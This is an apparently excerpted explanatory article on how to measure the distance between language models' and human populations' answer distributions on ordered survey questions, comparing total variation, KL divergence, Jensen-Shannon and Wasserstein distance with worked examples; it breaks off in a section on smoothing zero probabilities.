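# Choosing a distance measure for language models' answers to ordered survey questions

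## What is compared when a language model answers a survey?

A language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text to predict what text comes next. Researchers give these models multiple-choice questions from opinion polls and compare their answers with those of a human population. Some want to know whose views a chatbot reproduces when a user brings up guns or religion. Others hope to use models as stand-ins for respondents, for instance to try out a questionnaire before paying for a real survey. Both groups get two lists of percentages for each question, one from people and one from a model, and need a number for how far apart the lists are.

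The measured distance depends on the formula. Four are in common use (Wasserstein distance, Kullback-Leibler or KL divergence, Jensen-Shannon divergence and total variation), and they respond to different things. Before applying any of them, someone has to turn survey responses into percentages and get percentages out of a model. The second step is harder than it sounds.

### Ordered and unordered options

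An ordinal question has options with a natural order. Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions* gives the example "excellent, good, only fair, poor". Another example is a Likert scale, which measures agreement from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree". Pew generally keeps such options in order because this helps respondents place themselves, though it may reverse the order for some respondents. For example, in a question on abortion, half of one sample read the options from "legal in all cases" to "illegal in all cases", and the other half read them in reverse.

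A nominal question has options with no natural order. For example, *SimBench* (2025), a benchmark of how well language models simulate human behaviour, includes a question from an international survey on inequality about who should have the greatest responsibility for reducing income differences. The options include private companies, the government, trade unions and people with high incomes themselves. The question gives no reason to place trade unions between companies and the government, so the options could be listed in any order. Pew shuffles many such lists so that no option benefits from appearing first for every respondent.

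Whether a question's options are ordered affects how disagreement should be scored. If one person picks "excellent", a neighbour who picks "good" disagrees with them less than a neighbour who picks "poor". The options in the income question have no order, so any two different answers are equally far apart.

### The human shares

A question's opinion distribution is the share of answers that each option receives. When Pew Research Center (2021) asked Americans in July 2021 how much of a problem the federal budget deficit was, 50% called it a very big problem, 34% a moderately big one, 11% a small one and 3% no problem at all, while 1% gave no answer. To leave out the people who did not answer, a researcher divides each of the other four figures by their total, 98, and gets 51.0%, 34.7%, 11.2% and 3.1%. These four shares are the reference distribution, the human answers with which the model's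 answers are compared.

The share of respondents who chose each option is usually weighted. Pew's American Trends Panel consists of about 10,000 people whom Pew recruits through a random sample of postal addresses. Some kinds of people join or reply less often than others, so Pew corrects for this by giving each respondent a weight. An option's share is the sum of the weights of those who chose it, divided by the sum of all the weights. If young men are scarce in the sample, each young man in it counts for more than one person.

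OpinionQA is one of two datasets of reference distributions that recur in this research. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) built it from 15 Pew polls that ran between 2017 and 2021, and described it in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* It contains 1,498 questions, with weighted shares for the United States as a whole and for 60 demographic groups, such as Democrats, widowed people or people over 65. They used it to test nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs, all long since superseded.

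Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) extended the idea to other countries in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*. Their dataset, GlobalOpinionQA, has 2,556 questions, 2,203 from Pew's Global Attitudes surveys and 353 from the World Values Survey, with the share of respondents in each country who chose each option. They calculate these shares from plain counts, dividing the number of respondents in a country who chose an option by the number who answered the question.

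The reference distribution can change greatly with the choice of population. One GlobalOpinionQA question asks whether drinking alcohol is morally acceptable. *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, 2024) reproduces survey results in which 95% of respondents in Pakistan chose "morally unacceptable", compared with 6% in Japan and 9% in Britain. A model's answer distribution therefore cannot be close to those of all three countries at once.

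### Getting shares out of a model

In a survey of people, each person gives one answer, and the results show the share of people who chose each option. A language model is a single system, so it is not obvious what its shares are. Researchers obtain them in three main ways.

The standard method uses the model's own probabilities to calculate how its answers are distributed across the options. At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of a word) that might come next. Santurkar and colleagues wrote each question into a prompt with lettered options and recorded the probabilities of "A", "B", "C" and so on as the next token. Suppose the probabilities for four options are 0.30, 0.15, 0.04 and 0.01. They add up to 0.50 because the model also assigns probability to other tokens. Dividing each by 0.50 gives an opinion distribution of 60%, 30%, 8% and 2%.

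Reading the probabilities of the answer letters gives a whole distribution from one query. Rescaling those probabilities hides how much the letters held in total, so the shares look the same whether that total was 30% or 99%. In the OpinionQA tests it was at least 30% on average, which the researchers considered reasonable. The method also needs access to the probabilities. At the time, OpenAI's interface returned only the 100 most likely tokens and AI21's only 10, so the researchers had to put an upper bound on the probability of any letter missing from the list. A model may also assign a letter a higher probability for reasons unrelated to the option it labels.

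Another way is to collect answers and count them. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025), which compares human and model judgements on moral dilemmas, gives the model each dilemma once per human judgement and uses the fraction of "acceptable" verdicts as the model's share. Researchers can also vary the respondent described in the prompt. One prompt in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (2026) describes a man in his fifties, living in the United States in 2017, who believes in God and feels quite secure, and then asks for a single integer from 1 ("never justifiable") to 10 ("always justifiable"). As a shortcut, Meister and colleagues told the model to write 30 answers in a row, as a string of letters. Thirty answers can only produce shares in steps of one thirtieth, so even a perfect sampler would slightly miss the reference distribution.

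Models can also answer in free text instead of choosing a letter. In *Emulate or Estimate?*, Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026) let models reply as if in an interview, without showing them the options. A second model then sorted each reply into one of Pew's categories, but its sorting agreed only moderately well with an expert's (a Cohen's kappa of 0.66, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give). This method removes any preference for a letter, but the human shares still come from people who saw the options, and seeing them can change people's answers. After the 2008 presidential election, Pew Research Center found that 58% of respondents chose the economy as the issue that decided their vote when it was on a list, but only 35% named it when they weren't given a list. The effect may not be as large on an agreement scale.

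The last way is to ask the model for the percentages. The prompt names a population and the options, and the model writes a forecast such as A 25%, B 20%, C 45%, D 10%. This is a different task, because the model predicts how others answer the question instead of answering it. Grief-Albert and colleagues distinguish the two, calling answering "emulation" and predicting "estimation".

The choice among these methods has large effects. Meister and colleagues told a model the exact probability that a coin would land heads. The model's next-token probabilities for heads and tails were far from that figure, while the strings of 30 flips it wrote and the percentages it gave were much closer. The pattern held when they instructed models to answer real survey questions as a given demographic group. The table shows the average error, measured as the share of answers that would have to move to another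 option for the two distributions to match.

| Model | Option-letter probabilities | Written sequence of 30 answers | Stated percentages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.550 | 0.278 | 0.229 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.495 | 0.328 | 0.244 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.455 | 0.318 | 0.291 |

A uniform baseline, which gives every option the same share, had an error of 0.363. All three models do worse than this when judged by their letter probabilities, with GPT-4 the worst, but better when judged by the percentages they state, with GPT-4 the best. The ranking of the models reverses even though the questions, the people and the distance measure are the same.

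These models are old, but newer evidence supports the same conclusion. Grief-Albert and colleagues compared base models, which have only learned to continue text, with versions of the same models further trained as assistants. On 59 economic questions from Pew, the 32-billion-parameter Olmo base model had an error of 0.274 when it answered as individuals, against 0.427 for its assistant version. When asked for percentages, the assistant version had the lower error, at 0.185 against 0.223 for the base model. A score therefore depends on both the model and the method of questioning, so a comparison of distance measures is only fair if that method stays fixed.

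### Why not just compare the most common answer?

Checking only whether the model picks the answer most people pick would be simpler, but it ignores the people who answered differently. Meister and colleagues show this with a question from Pew's July 2021 poll, which asked how important believing in God is to being seen as a good and moral person. Of the respondents, 54.8% answered "important" and 45.2% "not important". A model that always answers "important" would get full marks, even though it never gives the answer that nearly half of respondents chose.

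A second, imaginary model gives "important" 45% and "not important" 55%. It would get no marks because it has the majority wrong, yet its shares differ from the public's by only 9.8 percentage points, compared with 45.2 for the model that got full marks. When a question is this evenly split, knowing the most common answer gives very little information about the population.

Santurkar and colleagues found that OpenAI's text-davinci-003 typically put more than 99% of its probability on a single option, even on contentious questions. Its answers resembled the most common views of liberals and moderates. Comparing only the most common answers would have made it look highly representative of Democrats, even though it missed the differences of opinion among them. Durmus and colleagues found the same pattern in the Anthropic model they tested. When asked whether a good democracy or a strong economy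 matters more, the model assigned a probability of 1.35% to "a strong economy", which 41.2% of Americans and 83.1% of Russians chose.

The split on God and morality also depends on the question's wording. A different Pew question asks whether belief in God is *necessary* to be moral and have good values. In March 2022, eight months after the poll above, 34% of Americans said it was, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans have become less likely to say belief in God is needed*; by March 2025 the figure was 31%. The two questions sound alike, but a model that matched one perfectly would be about 20 points off on the other if it answered both the same way.

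### From many questions to one score

Each distance describes a single question, so to rank models, researchers compute it for every question, usually subtract it from 1 to get a similarity, and take the mean. Santurkar and colleagues did this with a Wasserstein distance scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and Durmus and colleagues used the Jensen-Shannon distance. Meister and colleagues averaged total variation without subtracting it from 1, so lower numbers are better in their tables.

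Two models can have the same average similarity but differ widely on individual questions. A model with similarities of 0.95, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.40 on four questions averages 0.80, and so does a model with 0.80 on each. The average also weights every question equally, so subjects the pollster asked more about count for more. OpinionQA, for example, has 155 questions on attitudes to gender and 5 on terrorism.

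Readers also can't tell from the number alone whether 0.80 is good. Santurkar and colleagues addressed this by comparing people with other people. Each of their 60 demographic groups was closer to the American public as a whole than any of the nine models was. Most of the models were about as far from the public as Democrats and Republicans are from each other on climate change. These comparisons are easier to interpret than the number alone, but they also depend on the distance measure.

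### What a score does not claim

A high score does not mean that a model holds opinions. Santurkar and colleagues use the phrase "LM opinions" for brevity but do not regard models as having opinions. They think the answers reflect the people involved in making the model. Durmus and colleagues are also cautious about using these surveys, which were not designed for language models. A question that measures a person's attitude may measure something else, or nothing much, in a model.

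A close match between a model's answers and a population's is not necessarily desirable. A model that reproduced a population's answers exactly would also reproduce its prejudices, and no single set of answers on abortion can suit both Democrats and Republicans. Santurkar and colleagues therefore present OpinionQA as "a probe rather than a benchmark", a way to identify whom a model misrepresents, and warn developers against simply maximising how closely a model matches a population.

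A good score may mean less than it seems, even to researchers who want a model to reproduce the public's answers faithfully. Meister and colleagues asked crowd workers to guess how various groups of Americans would answer OpinionQA questions and a set of questions about books. The workers' average error was 0.250. GPT-4 did better, with an error of 0.204 when it stated percentages. But people are known to be poor judges of what their political opponents think, and no one would accept a survey made up of such guesses.

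## How do the four measures work, and what do they say about the same answers?

Suppose a survey asks people whether they agree with a statement and offers four options. Researchers put the same question to two language models, A and B. The table shows the reference distribution, H, and each model's opinion distribution. The figures are made up and simple enough to check by hand.

| Option | People (H) | Model A | Model B |
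|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly agree | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Agree | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Disagree | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Strongly disagree | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.30 |

Model A matches the public on both disagreeing options but often answers "agree" where people answer "strongly agree". Model B matches the public on the two middle options but gives too few answers at one end of the scale and too many at the other. B is closer to the public by total variation, KL divergence and Jensen-Shannon, but A is closer by Wasserstein distance.

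In the formulas below, P and Q are two opinion distributions, pᵢ and qᵢ are their shares for option i, and Σ means a sum over the options.

### Total variation

Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences in share:

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

For the two models this gives:

- TV(H, A) = ½ (0.30 + 0.30 + 0 + 0) = 0.30
- TV(H, B) = ½ (0.20 + 0 + 0 + 0.20) = 0.20

The formula halves the sum because the sum counts each misplaced answer twice, once at the option with too many answers and once at the option with too few. The result is the share of answers that would have to change. For model A, 30% of the answers would have to move from "agree" to "strongly agree". For model B, 20% would have to move from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree".

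Total variation is 0 when the distributions are equal and 1 when they have no option in common. It is symmetric, so TV(P, Q) equals TV(Q, P). Gibbs and Su (2002), in *On Choosing and Bounding Probability Metrics*, review ten ways of comparing distributions and warn that some authors leave out the factor of one half. Without that factor, values run from 0 to 2, and model A would score 0.60.

Total variation is also the largest error a model can make in the percentage of people choosing any option or group of options. For this question, the largest error is 30 points for model A and 20 for model B, and both models are off by that much if a newspaper reports only the "strongly agree" figure. If the newspaper instead adds the first two options together and reports that 70% of people agree, model A also gives 70%, while model B gives 50%.

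### KL divergence

KL divergence compares shares by their ratio instead of their difference:

KL(P||Q) = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

The first distribution supplies the weights. With the public first, an option counts in proportion to how many people chose it:

- KL(H||A) = 0.40 ln(0.40/0.10) + 0.30 ln(0.30/0.60) + 0 + 0 = 0.555 − 0.208 = 0.347
- KL(H||B) = 0.40 ln(0.40/0.20) + 0 + 0 + 0.10 ln(0.10/0.30) = 0.277 − 0.110 = 0.167

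The zeros come from options where the model matches the public, because the ratio is 1 and its logarithm is 0. A single term can be negative, but the total never is. The total is measured in nats because the logarithms are natural.

These numbers are easier to interpret after undoing the logarithm. For model A, e to the power 0.347 is 1.41, so the public's own shares give a respondent's answer 1.41 times the probability that the model gives it, taking the geometric mean across respondents. For model B the factor is 1.18. Model A does badly because it gives the most popular answer only a quarter of the probability it should have.

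KL divergence uses ratios, so it can differ between cases where total variation is the same. Gibbs and Su give an example with ten outcomes. One distribution puts 0.6 on a single outcome and 0.1 on each of four others, and another puts 0.2 on each of five. Both have a total variation distance of 0.5 from the uniform distribution over all ten outcomes, but their KL divergences from it are 1.075 and 0.693. Total variation measures how much share is out of place, and KL divergence also depends on how unevenly the error is spread.

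KL divergence is not symmetric. If the model comes first, the model's shares supply the weights:

- KL(A||H) = 0.10 ln(0.10/0.40) + 0.60 ln(0.60/0.30) = −0.139 + 0.416 = 0.277
- KL(B||H) = 0.20 ln(0.20/0.40) + 0.30 ln(0.30/0.10) = −0.139 + 0.330 = 0.191

Model B is still closer, but by much less. Anyone who reports KL divergence therefore has to state which distribution comes first. From here on, the public's distribution comes first.

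KL divergence also has no upper limit, and it is infinite when a model gives zero probability to an answer that someone chose, which makes it awkward as a score. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026) average a model's distances over all questions and require each distance to lie between 0 and 1. They list KL divergence among the measures researchers use for survey answers, but it would have to be rescaled before it could be included in that average.

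### Jensen-Shannon divergence and distance

*Divergence measures based on the Shannon entropy* (Lin, 1991) introduced a family of measures that avoid the infinite values. The Jensen-Shannon divergence compares the two distributions with their midpoint, M, rather than with each other. M's share for each option is the average of the two distributions' shares, so it is above zero wherever either of them is.

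JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P||M) + ½ KL(Q||M)

The Jensen-Shannon distance is the square root of this. The steps below use base-2 logarithms, which give results in bits.

For model A, the midpoint is (0.25, 0.45, 0.20, 0.10):

- KL(H||M) = 0.40 log₂(0.40/0.25) + 0.30 log₂(0.30/0.45) = 0.271 − 0.175 = 0.096
- KL(A||M) = 0.10 log₂(0.10/0.25) + 0.60 log₂(0.60/0.45) = −0.132 + 0.249 = 0.117
- The divergence is their average, 0.106, and the distance is √0.106 = 0.326

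For model B, the midpoint is (0.30, 0.30, 0.20, 0.20):

- KL(H||M) = 0.40 log₂(0.40/0.30) + 0.10 log₂(0.10/0.20) = 0.166 − 0.100 = 0.066
- KL(B||M) = 0.20 log₂(0.20/0.30) + 0.30 log₂(0.30/0.20) = −0.117 + 0.175 = 0.058
- The divergence is 0.062 and the distance, before rounding the divergence, is 0.250

Both versions are symmetric, and in base 2 both run from 0 to 1.

The divergence in bits measures how much an answer reveals, on average, about whether it came from the public or the model, if a fair coin toss decides which one it is drawn from. Knowing the source for certain takes one bit of information. An answer provides an average of 0.106 bits when the model is A and 0.062 when it is B, so A is slightly easier to tell apart from people. Total variation (TV) gives the probability that the best possible judge, seeing only the answer, guesses its source correctly. This probability is (1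 + TV)/2, which is 65% for A and 60% for B.

### Wasserstein distance

Shuffling the options and their shares together would change the Wasserstein distance but not the three measures described so far, because only Wasserstein distance depends on how far along the scale an answer has to move. Santurkar and colleagues chose it for OpinionQA for that reason.

Its definition asks for the cheapest way to turn one distribution into the other, where the cost is the share moved times the number of steps. On an ordered scale nobody has to search for the cheapest plan, because the cost equals the sum of the absolute differences in cumulative share:

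W(P, Q) = Σ |Fᵢ − Gᵢ|

Here Fᵢ is the share that P gives to option i and all the options before it, and Gᵢ is the same for Q.

| Up to and including | H | Model A | Model B | Gap for A | Gap for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly agree | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Agree | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Disagree | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Strongly disagree | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
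| Sum | | | | 0.30 | 0.60 |

The sum works because a minimum share of the answers has to cross each boundary on the scale. The public has 70% of its answers on the agreeing side of the boundary between "agree" and "disagree", and model B has 50%. Any plan for correcting model B must therefore move at least 20% of the answers across that boundary, and each crossing is one step. The same holds at the other two boundaries. Adding up the three gives the smallest possible total movement, which is achieved by moving 20% of the answers from one end of the scale to the other.

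The normalised Wasserstein distance is the Wasserstein distance divided by the distance between the two end options, which is three steps on a four-point scale. It is 0.30/3 = 0.10 for model A and 0.60/3 = 0.20 for model B. It ranges from 0 to 1, and is 1 only when all respondents choose one end option and the model always chooses the other. Like total variation, it is symmetric.

The normalised distance is also the average error across all the places where a pollster could cut the scale in two. A four-point scale has three such cuts: after "strongly agree", after "agree" and after "disagree". Model A's error is 30 points at the first cut and zero at the other two, which averages to 10 points. Model B's error is 20 points at every cut, so its average is 20 points.

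*ChronoCulture* (Saha, Khurana and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula but multiplies each gap by the distance between the neighbouring options. This makes no difference when the options are evenly spaced, because that distance is then 1. The paper also measures how far public opinion moved in 72 countries between an older and a newer survey. These shifts help put the models' normalised distances from the public in context, which are 0.10 for model A and 0.20 for model B. Of 10,360 comparisons between the surveys, 2,607 showed a normalised distance of 0.03 or less, about a fifth reached 0.10, and only 390, or fewer than 4%, reached 0.20.

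### The results side by side

| Measure | Range | Symmetric | Model A | Model B | Closer model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0 to 1 | Yes | 0.30 | 0.20 | B |
| KL divergence, public first, in nats | 0 to infinity | No | 0.347 | 0.167 | B |
| Jensen-Shannon distance, base 2 | 0 to 1 | Yes | 0.326 | 0.250 | B |
| Normalised Wasserstein distance | 0 to 1 | Yes | 0.10 | 0.20 | A |

Model A has more misplaced answers than Model B, but each is only one step from where it belongs, while each of Model B's is three steps away. The first three measures don't take the number of steps into account, so they don't count A's near misses as smaller errors. All four results are correct, but they describe different properties of the same percentages, and a researcher has to decide which property matters.

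Durmus and colleagues scored similarity on GlobalOpinionQA as 1 minus the Jensen-Shannon distance, and described their method as "agnostic to the specific metric used". Their averaging over questions does work with any similarity measure, but the choice of measure can change how the models rank. On this question, model A would get 0.674 and model B 0.750 with their measure, whereas A would get 0.90 and B 0.80 with 1 minus the normalised Wasserstein distance.

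Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, makes the distance measure an explicit part of the similarity formula. The study compares people's opinions with those of reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. It uses Wasserstein distance where the options have an order and Jensen-Shannon distance where they do not. Elle divides each distance by its largest possible value before converting it to a similarity. This puts both measures on a scale from 0 to 1, but their scores are still not interchangeable, as the example shows.

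### Divergence or distance, and in which base?

"Jensen-Shannon" on its own can refer to at least four different numbers, because a researcher may or may not take the square root and may use base-2 or natural logarithms. The abbreviation JSD adds to the confusion, because some authors use it for the divergence and others, including Elle, use it for the distance. The table shows all four versions for the same two models.

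| Version | Model A | Model B | Largest possible value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divergence, natural logarithm | 0.074 | 0.043 | 0.693 |
| Divergence, base 2 | 0.106 | 0.062 | 1 |
| Distance, natural logarithm | 0.271 | 0.208 | 0.833 |
| Distance, base 2 | 0.326 | 0.250 | 1 |

Taking the square root makes the larger difference. One minus the base-2 divergence gives model A a similarity of 0.894, while one minus the distance gives it 0.674. A reader who confused the two could see a 0.22 improvement in a model that had not changed. That is nearly three times the difference between A and B on the distance, and five times their difference on the divergence.

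On a single question, all four versions rank the models in the same order. When averaged over several questions, divergence and distance can rank them differently, because taking the square root shrinks large divergences relative to small ones. Being very wrong on a few questions therefore hurts a model less under the mean distance. Suppose one model has a divergence of 0.04 on each of two questions, and another has 0 on the first and 0.09 on the second. The first model looks better on mean divergence, with 0.04 against 0.045. The distances are 0.20 and 0.20 for the first model and 0 and 0.30 for the second, so the second looks better on mean distance, with 0.15 against 0.20.

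One mathematical reason to prefer the square root of the Jensen-Shannon divergence to the divergence itself is that the root is a metric, as Endres and Schindelin (2003) showed in *A new metric for probability distributions*. A metric is symmetric, is zero only when the two distributions are equal, and obeys the triangle inequality, so the distance between two distributions is never more than the sum of their distances from a third. For example, if a model is within 0.10 of Democrats and Democrats are within 0.15 of the public, the model must be within 0.25 of the public. Total variation and Wasserstein distance are also metrics, but KL divergence is not.

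The divergence itself fails the test. For example, suppose everyone in one population answers yes to a yes-or-no question, everyone in another answers no, and a third population splits evenly. In base 2, the divergence between the two unanimous populations is 1, but each is only 0.311 from the divided one, so a detour through the divided population totals only 0.623. Taking the square root makes each half of the detour 0.558 and the total 1.116, which is longer than the direct distance, still 1.

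The base of the logarithm only changes the unit. Dividing a KL or Jensen-Shannon divergence in nats by 0.693, the natural logarithm of 2, converts it to bits, so model A's KL divergence of 0.347 nats is 0.5 bits and model B's 0.167 nats is 0.242 bits. The Jensen-Shannon distance is the square root of the divergence, so its divisor is the square root of 0.693, or 0.833. Because every value of a measure changes by the same factor, the base cannot alter a ranking, even after averaging. It does alter similarity scores calculated as 1 minus the Jensen-Shannon distance. With natural logarithms, these scores cannot fall below 0.167, so a model that shared no answers with the public would still score 0.167.

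Elle gives 1 as the largest possible Jensen-Shannon distance, which is true only in base 2. Durmus and colleagues do not give a base where they define their similarity score. The *jensenshannon* function in SciPy, a widely used Python library, returns the distance and uses natural logarithms by default. A researcher who doesn't set the base gets 0.271 for model A instead of the base-2 value of 0.326, and may not notice. Other packages return the divergence but label it a distance. Readers can compare Jensen-Shannon scores across papers only if each paper states the base and whether it took the square root.

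### How the measures limit one another

Although the measures can disagree about which model is closer, they are not independent. Knowing one of them restricts what the others can be.

Total variation is a special case of Wasserstein distance. Suppose any two different answers are a distance of 1 apart, so that moving an answer from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" counts the same as moving it from "agree" to "strongly agree". The Wasserstein distance is then the smallest share of answers that must move to make the two distributions match, which is total variation. *Optimal Bounds between f-Divergences and Integral Probability Metrics* (2020) states the general result that the two measures coincide when every pair of different points is equally far apart. Using total variation on an agreement scale therefore means treating all wrong answers as equally wrong.

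When distance does count, total variation still sets limits. On a scale with N evenly spaced options, an answer that changes has to move at least one step and can move at most N − 1. Any plan must move at least a share equal to TV, so the Wasserstein distance cannot be less than TV. A plan that moves exactly that share costs at most N − 1 steps for each answer, so the distance cannot exceed (N − 1) × TV. Gibbs and Su prove the same pair of limits for any finite set of points. Dividing by N − 1 gives the limits for the normalised form:

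TV/(N − 1) ≤ normalised Wasserstein distance ≤ TV

Model A has a total variation of 0.30, so its normalised Wasserstein distance must lie between 0.10 and 0.30. The distance is 0.10, the lowest possible value, because all the model's errors are one step long. Model B has a total variation of 0.20, so its distance must lie between 0.067 and 0.20. The distance is 0.20, the highest possible value, because all the model's errors span the full scale.

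An alignment score based on the normalised Wasserstein distance is therefore never lower than one based on total variation, and is usually higher. The possible difference grows with the number of options. On a ten-point scale, a model could have 45% of its answers in the wrong place, each only one point off. Its total variation would be 0.45 and its normalised Wasserstein distance 0.05. The corresponding similarities would be 0.55 and 0.95, so the model could appear well aligned simply because of the measure used.

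The same pattern appears in real survey data. In one comparison, *ChronoCulture* looks at how much conflict Americans saw between the unemployed and people with jobs in 1987 and 1992. The share who saw very strong conflict rose from 9.8% to 12.6%, and the share who saw "not very strong" conflict fell from 43.3% to 38.8%, with smaller changes in the other two options. Saha and colleagues report a normalised Wasserstein distance of 0.024. The same percentages give a total variation of 0.045, nearly twice as large.

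When a question has only two options, their order makes no difference, and the normalised Wasserstein distance equals TV. This is because N − 1 is 1, so both limits on the distance equal TV. In the Pew question on belief in God and morality, the model that always answers "important" is 0.452 from the public on both measures.

In nats, KL divergence is at least twice the square of total variation. Gibbs and Su attribute this result, also known as Pinsker's inequality, to Kullback. For model A, the minimum is 2 × 0.30² = 0.18 and the actual value is 0.347. For model B, the minimum is 0.08 and the actual value is 0.167. A small KL divergence therefore guarantees a small total variation, and with it a small normalised Wasserstein distance. The reverse is not true, because a tiny error in share can produce a very large ratio.

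The same inequality gives a minimum for the Jensen-Shannon distance. Each distribution is half as far from the midpoint, in total variation, as it is from the other distribution. Each of the two KL divergences in the formula is therefore at least 2 × (TV/2)², or TV²/2 nats. Converting to base 2 and taking the square root gives a distance of at least 0.85 × TV. The base-2 divergence never exceeds total variation, so the distance cannot exceed √TV. Model A's distance is 0.326, within its bounds of 0.255 and 0.548.

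*Jensen–Shannon divergence and the variation distance* bounds the divergence above and below in terms of the squared variation distance, and the square also explains why the divergence looks so small when two distributions are close. Halving a small error typically cuts the divergence to about a quarter but the Jensen–Shannon distance only to about half. For the American survey above, the base-2 divergence is 0.002 and the distance is 0.048, close to the total variation of 0.045.

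The Jensen-Shannon distance can be larger or smaller than total variation, even on a question with two options. It is larger for the model that always answers "important" and never gives the other answer (0.524, compared with 0.452). It is slightly smaller for the model from the same example that gets both shares roughly right, with 45% "important" and 55% "not important" (0.083, compared with 0.098).

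These limits show that a score means little without the name of its measure. Suppose a model has an alignment score of 0.80 on a four-option question under the normalised Wasserstein distance. Its total variation is then at least 0.20, so its Jensen-Shannon distance is at least 0.17 and a score based on that distance is at most 0.83. Model B is one such model, and its Jensen-Shannon score is 0.75. If the errors were all one step long, the total variation would be 0.60 and the Jensen-Shannon score no higher than 0.49.

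## Why does KL divergence fail when an option has zero probability?

Suppose a third model, C, answers the same four-option question with the shares 0.45, 0.35, 0.20 and 0. It chooses the two agreeing options slightly too often and never chooses "strongly disagree", which 10% of the public chose. C is closer to the public than models A and B by total variation (0.10), Jensen-Shannon distance (0.229) and normalised Wasserstein distance (0.083), but its KL divergence, with the public's distribution as the first argument, is infinite.

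### The term that becomes infinite

KL(H||C) has one term for each option:

- Strongly agree: 0.40 ln(0.40/0.45) = −0.047
- Agree: 0.30 ln(0.30/0.35) = −0.046
- Disagree: 0.20 ln(0.20/0.20) = 0
- Strongly disagree: 0.10 ln(0.10/0)

The last term divides by zero. If C's share for "strongly disagree" were 0.001, the ratio would be 100 and the term 0.46. If it were one in a million, the ratio would be 100,000 and the term 1.15. The term grows without limit as the share shrinks, and the other three terms cannot offset it. A single infinite value also makes the average across questions infinite, however closely the answers to the other questions match.

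KL divergence is infinite even if only a small share of people chose the option to which the model gives zero probability. Meister and colleagues use a three-option example to explain why they chose total variation for their benchmark. They compare the distributions (0.60, 0.35, 0.05) and (0.60, 0.40, 0). The total variation is 0.05, because changing one answer in twenty would make the distributions match, but the KL divergence of the first from the second is infinite.

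### Which zeros break which direction

In the opposite direction, the same example gives a KL divergence of only 0.053 nats. The first distribution supplies the weights, so an option with zero probability in it drops out of the sum. The divergence is infinite only when the second distribution gives zero probability to an option that has a nonzero probability in the first.

| Public's share of an option | Model's share | KL with the public first | KL with the model first |
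|---|---|---|---|
| Above zero | Zero | Infinite | Term is 0 |
| Zero | Above zero | Term is 0 | Infinite |
| Zero | Zero | Term is 0 | Term is 0 |

Hong, Caldas and Liu warn in *Hypothesis Testing for Quantifying LLM-Human Misalignment in Multiple Choice Settings* (2025) that reversing the order of the two distributions could change the conclusion about how well a model represents people. Model C, for example, is the best of the three when the model comes first, with a KL divergence from the public of 0.107 compared with 0.191 for B and 0.277 for A, but the worst when the public comes first.

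Meister and colleagues reject KL divergence for survey answers because sometimes no respondent picks an option, and sometimes the model's written answers leave one out. Each kind of zero can make KL divergence infinite in only one direction. A researcher who always puts the public's distribution first can therefore ignore options that no respondent chose and only has to handle those missing from the model's answers.

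### Where the zeros come from

Options that no human respondent chose occur mostly in small groups. In a Pew poll of about 2,600 people described in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* (Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues, 2025), Muslims made up 0.7% of respondents and Hindus 0.9%, or roughly 18 and 23 people. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026), which compares models with narrow groups in the World Values Survey, warns that 15 respondents give a less stable distribution than 350. If 5% of a group holds a view, a random sample of 15 will miss it 46% of the time. Even if all ten answers on a scale were equally popular, 15 people would leave two unchosen on average.

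A language model's own probabilities are always above zero, because the formula that turns its raw token scores into probabilities (the softmax) gives every token a positive probability, though it may be tiny. Zeros appear when researchers estimate probabilities by counting collected answers, ask the model for percentages, or see only part of its output.

Short samples can miss rare answers, as small polls do. Even a perfect sampler giving 30 answers would leave out an option with a 5% probability about 21% of the time.

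A model that states percentages can give an option 0%. *Adaptive Querying with AI Persona Priors* (2026) prompts GPT-5-mini to avoid probabilities of 0 or 1 unless the described person's profile makes every other answer essentially impossible. This should reduce the number of zeros, but the model must then write a small number instead, and KL divergence is very sensitive to whether that number is 2% or 0.1%.

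An answer letter may also lack a reported probability because some interfaces return only the most likely tokens. Santurkar and colleagues gave a missing letter either the probability not covered by the returned tokens or the lowest probability among those tokens, whichever was smaller. Suppose an interface returns ten tokens with a total probability of 0.97, and the least likely has 0.004. The missing letter cannot have more than the remaining 0.03, and it cannot have more than 0.004 or it would be on the list, so it gets 0.004.

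This is an upper bound, and the true probability could be a thousand times smaller. The difference hardly affects Wasserstein distance, which OpinionQA uses, because at most a few thousandths of the probability would move. The same difference could determine most of the KL divergence.

Rounding can turn a tiny probability into zero. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) had to correct for these zeros before calculating KL divergence.

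### Does smoothing solve the problem?

The usual remedy is smoothing, which adds a small probability to every option so that none is zero. Adding 0.01 to each of model C's shares gives 0.46, 0.36, 0.21 and 0.01. These sum to 1.04, so dividing each by 1.04 makes them a distribution again. The KL divergence is then finite, but its value depends on the amount added.

| Amount added to each option | C's share for "strongly disagree" | KL(H, C) in nats, public first | C's place among the three models |
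|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.96% | 0.149 | Best |
| 0.005 | 0.49% | 0.212 | Second |
| 0.001 | 0.10% | 0.368 | Worst |
| 0.0001 | 0.01% | 0.598 | Worst |
| 0.0000001 | 0.00001% | 1.288 | Worst |

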